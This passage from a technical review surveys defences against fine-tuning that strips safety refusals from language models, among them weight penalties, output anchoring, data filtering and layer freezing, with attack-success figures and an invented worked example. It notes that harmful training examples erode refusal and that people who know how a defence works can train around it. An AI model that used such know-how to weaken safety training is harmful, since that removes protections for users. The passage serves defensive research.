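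It's also unclear whether the alignment direction matters. Yang and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.0006 between it and the updates from harmful training, so less than a millionth of such an update's squared length lies along it. The penalty applies to the rest of the update, which is nearly all of it, so it works much like a plain limit on weight change. The right control would be an equally strong penalty on the entire update.

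How well a repair to the weights works can also depend on ordinary training choices. Lee and colleagues took four models whose attention matrices had been fine-tuned briefly and removed the two largest directions from each weight update, which restored refusal to between 76% and 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in that setting, 74% when fine-tuning also covered the MLPs, and 35% when that wider fine-tuning ran for eight passes instead of three.

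### Constraining the outputs

Defences can also ignore the model's internals and hold its answers close to the aligned model's. A common way is to penalise the divergence between their predictions:

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds on this idea with a method called SAFT, which searches for small perturbations that push the model's predictions away from those of a frozen aligned copy, and trains the model to resist them. A second part, RepAnchor, penalises changes in the hidden states of the most vulnerable layers. The study compared the combination with earlier defences on benign data.

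| Defence | ASR, medical data | ASR, finance data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| SAFT with RepAnchor | 4.0% | 2.0% |

*Results from Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning. The ASR before fine-tuning was 4.5%.*

On medical data, Vaccine did far more damage than having no defence. Its designers meant it for the safety training stage, where it disturbs the model's internal states while the model learns to keep refusing. The researchers attribute the failure to Vaccine following the gradient of the task's loss, which has no harmful examples to guide it when the data are benign. If they ran Vaccine during the customer's training, it would have made the new task robust instead of refusal, and Vaccine might do better at its intended stage. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested Vaccine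 with 10% harmful data and found that it gave weak protection, with 62.5% of answers harmful compared with 70.7% without any defence.

The authors of the benign study argue that fine-tuning damages the model's outputs rather than its representations, because the representations hardly changed. They measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold the hidden states for the same prompts before and after training, with the averages subtracted, the usual linear form is

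$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

A score of 1 means the prompts have the same pattern of similarities in both models. The average score stayed above 0.988. The largest changes came within 50 to 250 training steps, in layers 28 to 32 for code and finance data, and in layers 18 to 22 for medical data.

A high CKA doesn't rule out serious internal damage, because the score depends mostly on the directions in which states vary most. Suppose states have a variance of 100 along a coordinate for topic and 1 along an independent coordinate for refusal. If fine-tuning sets the refusal coordinate to zero for every prompt, CKA is still 0.99995. The output-level explanation fits Cao and colleagues' probe results, but CKA is weak evidence for it. RepAnchor's success doesn't show whether the damage is internal or at the output, because the defence protects hidden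 states as well.

Lu and colleagues argue for placing defences near the output because limits on total change can fail. They trained a model on harmful examples while restricting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the original weights barely changed (0.90 to 0.88), but harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. In a similar test with hidden states, the drift stayed nearly constant while harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. These runs trained the model directly against refusal. Benign training puts less pressure on refusal, so the same limits might work better there.

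Their own defence stores the aligned model's final hidden state $h_{\text{ref}}$ for a few harmful requests and penalises any departure from it:

$$\text{task loss} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_k)\|^2$$

With eight stored requests, the rate of harmful answers averaged 5.7% across four tasks, compared with 25.1% for Qi, Panda and colleagues' constraint on the opening tokens. The average task score was about the same as without a defence. Only a fixed output matrix follows the final state, so holding that state in place also holds the next-token scores in place. This makes the method close to distillation on stored requests, which also works when researchers treat the problem as forgetting. Its success is not evidence that fine-tuning had broken a particular structure inside the model.

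### Filtering the training data

A provider can also use a located layer to decide which examples to leave out. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counted how many harmless but alarming requests the model refused. The layer with the largest effect was the 13th in Llama 3 and 3.1 and the 18th in Qwen2.5. They then scored each training example by its state $r$ at that layer:

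$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average state for harmful requests with compliant answers, and $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for the same requests with refusals.

The score identifies damaging examples well. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39.0%, while training on 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5%. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to zero.

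Filtering helped much less. Li and colleagues removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from sets of 10,000 on code, medicine and mathematics. This lowered the ASR by 0 to 6 percentage points compared with removing 2,000 at random, with little effect on task scores. The remaining examples evidently still cause much of the loss of safety, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering alone can't fully prevent it.

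The filter may also be detecting format. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples for Llama 3.1, 872 had answers written point by point, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000, and the answers were about two and a half times as long as usual. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that list-style answers weaken refusal. Comparing the filter with one based only on length and list format would show how much the internal layer adds.

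### Freezing the layers where refusal returns

Lee and colleagues tested the assumption behind these defences most directly, by locating the damage and then protecting that location. They patched the original states, one layer at a time, into each of their six models trained on harmful examples. They defined the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching restored at least half of the refusals that it restored at the last layer.

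They then froze every layer up to about that depth and repeated the training. If the damage had to occur in those layers, the model should still have refused harmful requests.

| Model | Frozen layers | Transition before freezing | Transition after freezing | Refusal after freezing | Unsafe answers, no freeze | Unsafe answers, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 15 | 27–28 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
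| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 of 32 | 15 | 17 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 of 32 | 15–18 | 18 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 of 40 | 19 | 22–23 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 31 | 35–40 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 36–40 | 43 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

*Results from Lee and colleagues after training on 100 harmful examples. Ranges cover repeated runs, and layer numbers start at 0. The original models refused 91% to 100% of the requests.*

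Freezing layers left refusal near zero in all six models, and the damage appeared in the layers that could still change. Some of this shift is inevitable because frozen layers are identical in both models, so copying a state from one of them restores nothing, and the transition has to lie above the boundary. The result for Llama is more informative because its transition moved to ten layers above the boundary. When the team froze only layers 0 to 5, the transition stayed at layer 15.

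The refusal rate understates how useful freezing was. With freezing, a separate safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe in every model. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network reduced unsafe answers much less. Many of the remaining answers repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical, which doesn't match a stock refusal but doesn't help the user either.

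Freezing worked better against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with the freeze and at most 5% without it. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. The team also trained Llama on a mixture of 95 benign examples and five harmful ones. With the freeze, it refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned most of the task. Without the freeze, it refused at most 10%. When the mixture contained 15 harmful examples, the refusal rate with the freeze fell to between 8% and 14%.

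An earlier defence, SPPFT, freezes a band of middle layers that its developers had linked to safety. Lee and colleagues found that models using the published bands refused only 0% to 19% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. This was no clear improvement over freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on Du and colleagues' benign reasoning data, SPPFT lowered the attack success rate from 61.2% to 47.4%, but it also lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 59.6%. Lee and colleagues also found that people who know how a defence works can train around it, so none of these methods is reliable against a customer who wants to remove refusals.

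### Why restoring refusal somewhere doesn't mean protecting it there

Patching shows where restoring a clean state is enough to bring back refusal in one model that has already been fine-tuned. That location may not be the right one to freeze, because freezing changes the training and can produce a model with different damage.

Suppose the lower half of a network multiplies a refusal signal by $a$ and the upper half multiplies it by $b$, and the model refuses when $ab$ is greater than 1. In the aligned model, $a = b = 2$, so the product is 4. Fine-tuning lowers $a$ to 0.25, the product falls to 0.5, and refusals stop. Replacing the lower half's output with that of the aligned model brings the product back to 4, which correctly locates the damage in the lower half. But if the provider freezes $a$ at 2 and repeats the fine-tuning, training can lower $b$ to 0.25 instead, which brings the product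 back to 0.5 and stops refusals again.

The patch gave a correct result for the first model, but it didn't test how easily training could change $b$. A behaviour that depends on many layers in sequence can fail at any of them. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result for factual knowledge from Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that the layer where patching locates a fact is not the best layer for editing it.

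Protecting a located part of the model may still work when the fine-tuning data is benign. Training on harmful examples keeps weakening refusal until changes elsewhere in the model bypass the frozen layers, whereas benign training may damage refusal only as a side effect. If so, freezing the layers where refusal is most easily damaged might be enough. Lee and colleagues' low-dose results fit this idea, but they didn't test whether freezing layers at the depths they measured preserves refusal after purely benign training.

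### Choosing a defence for benign customer data

Suppose a provider uses LoRA to train a chat model on 5,000 harmless customer-support conversations. The task score rises from 60 to 80, but the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 2% to 35%. Over-refusal falls from 20% to 8%, and general exam scores don't change. These numbers are invented, but several of the experiments show a similar pattern.

The provider should first repeat the training with at least three random seeds, since the ASR can vary widely between seeds. It should then try a lower learning rate and other gentler settings, which Kim and colleagues found could prevent much of the loss. If the ASR is still too high, the provider can apply frozen probes at the request and template tokens, using requests from new sources and, as a control, a probe for an unrelated property.

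| Result | Defence to try first |
|---|---|
| ASR hardly rises | None, but test again when the data change |
| Gentler training prevents most of the rise | Keep the gentler settings |
| General exam scores fall along with refusal | Limit the overall change, for example with weight averaging |
| Refusal falls, exam scores hold and the request-token probe still works | Distillation on stored requests, or another output constraint |
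| Frozen and newly fitted probes both fail at the request token | Supervised replay with harmful and harmless requests |
| Removing high-scoring examples helps more than removing random ones | Data filtering, combined with another defence |
| A check finds a few harmful examples in the data | Remove them, and consider freezing lower layers in case others remain |

In this case, gentler training lowers the attack success rate to 18%. The probe still works at the request token but has lost half of its separation at the template token, so the provider tries distillation and compares it with supervised replay. Both use the same stored mix of harmful and harmless requests. The control uses the same customer data and number of updates, without the extra loss.

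| Version | ASR | Over-refusal | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 20% | 60 |
| Gentler training | 18% | 10% | 79 |
| Matched control | 17% | 10% | 79 |
| Distillation | 4% | 21% | 78 |
| Supervised replay | 1% | 48% | 78 |

*Invented results for the example.*

Distillation is the better choice here. It brings both refusal measures close to the original model's while lowering the task score by one point, and the control shows that the extra loss is responsible. Replay has a lower ASR, but the model then refuses nearly half of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test. If the original model had complied with 30% of harmful requests, distillation would preserve that weakness, and supervised replay with more harmless examples would be the better choice.

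Other defences need different controls. A provider should compare a penalty on refusal directions with an equally strong penalty on unrelated directions, and freezing the chosen layers with freezing the same number of other layers. It should compare a filtered weight update with the unfiltered update scaled down to the same length. Before release, the provider should measure attack success rate, over-refusal and task score again on requests it did not use to choose the defence.
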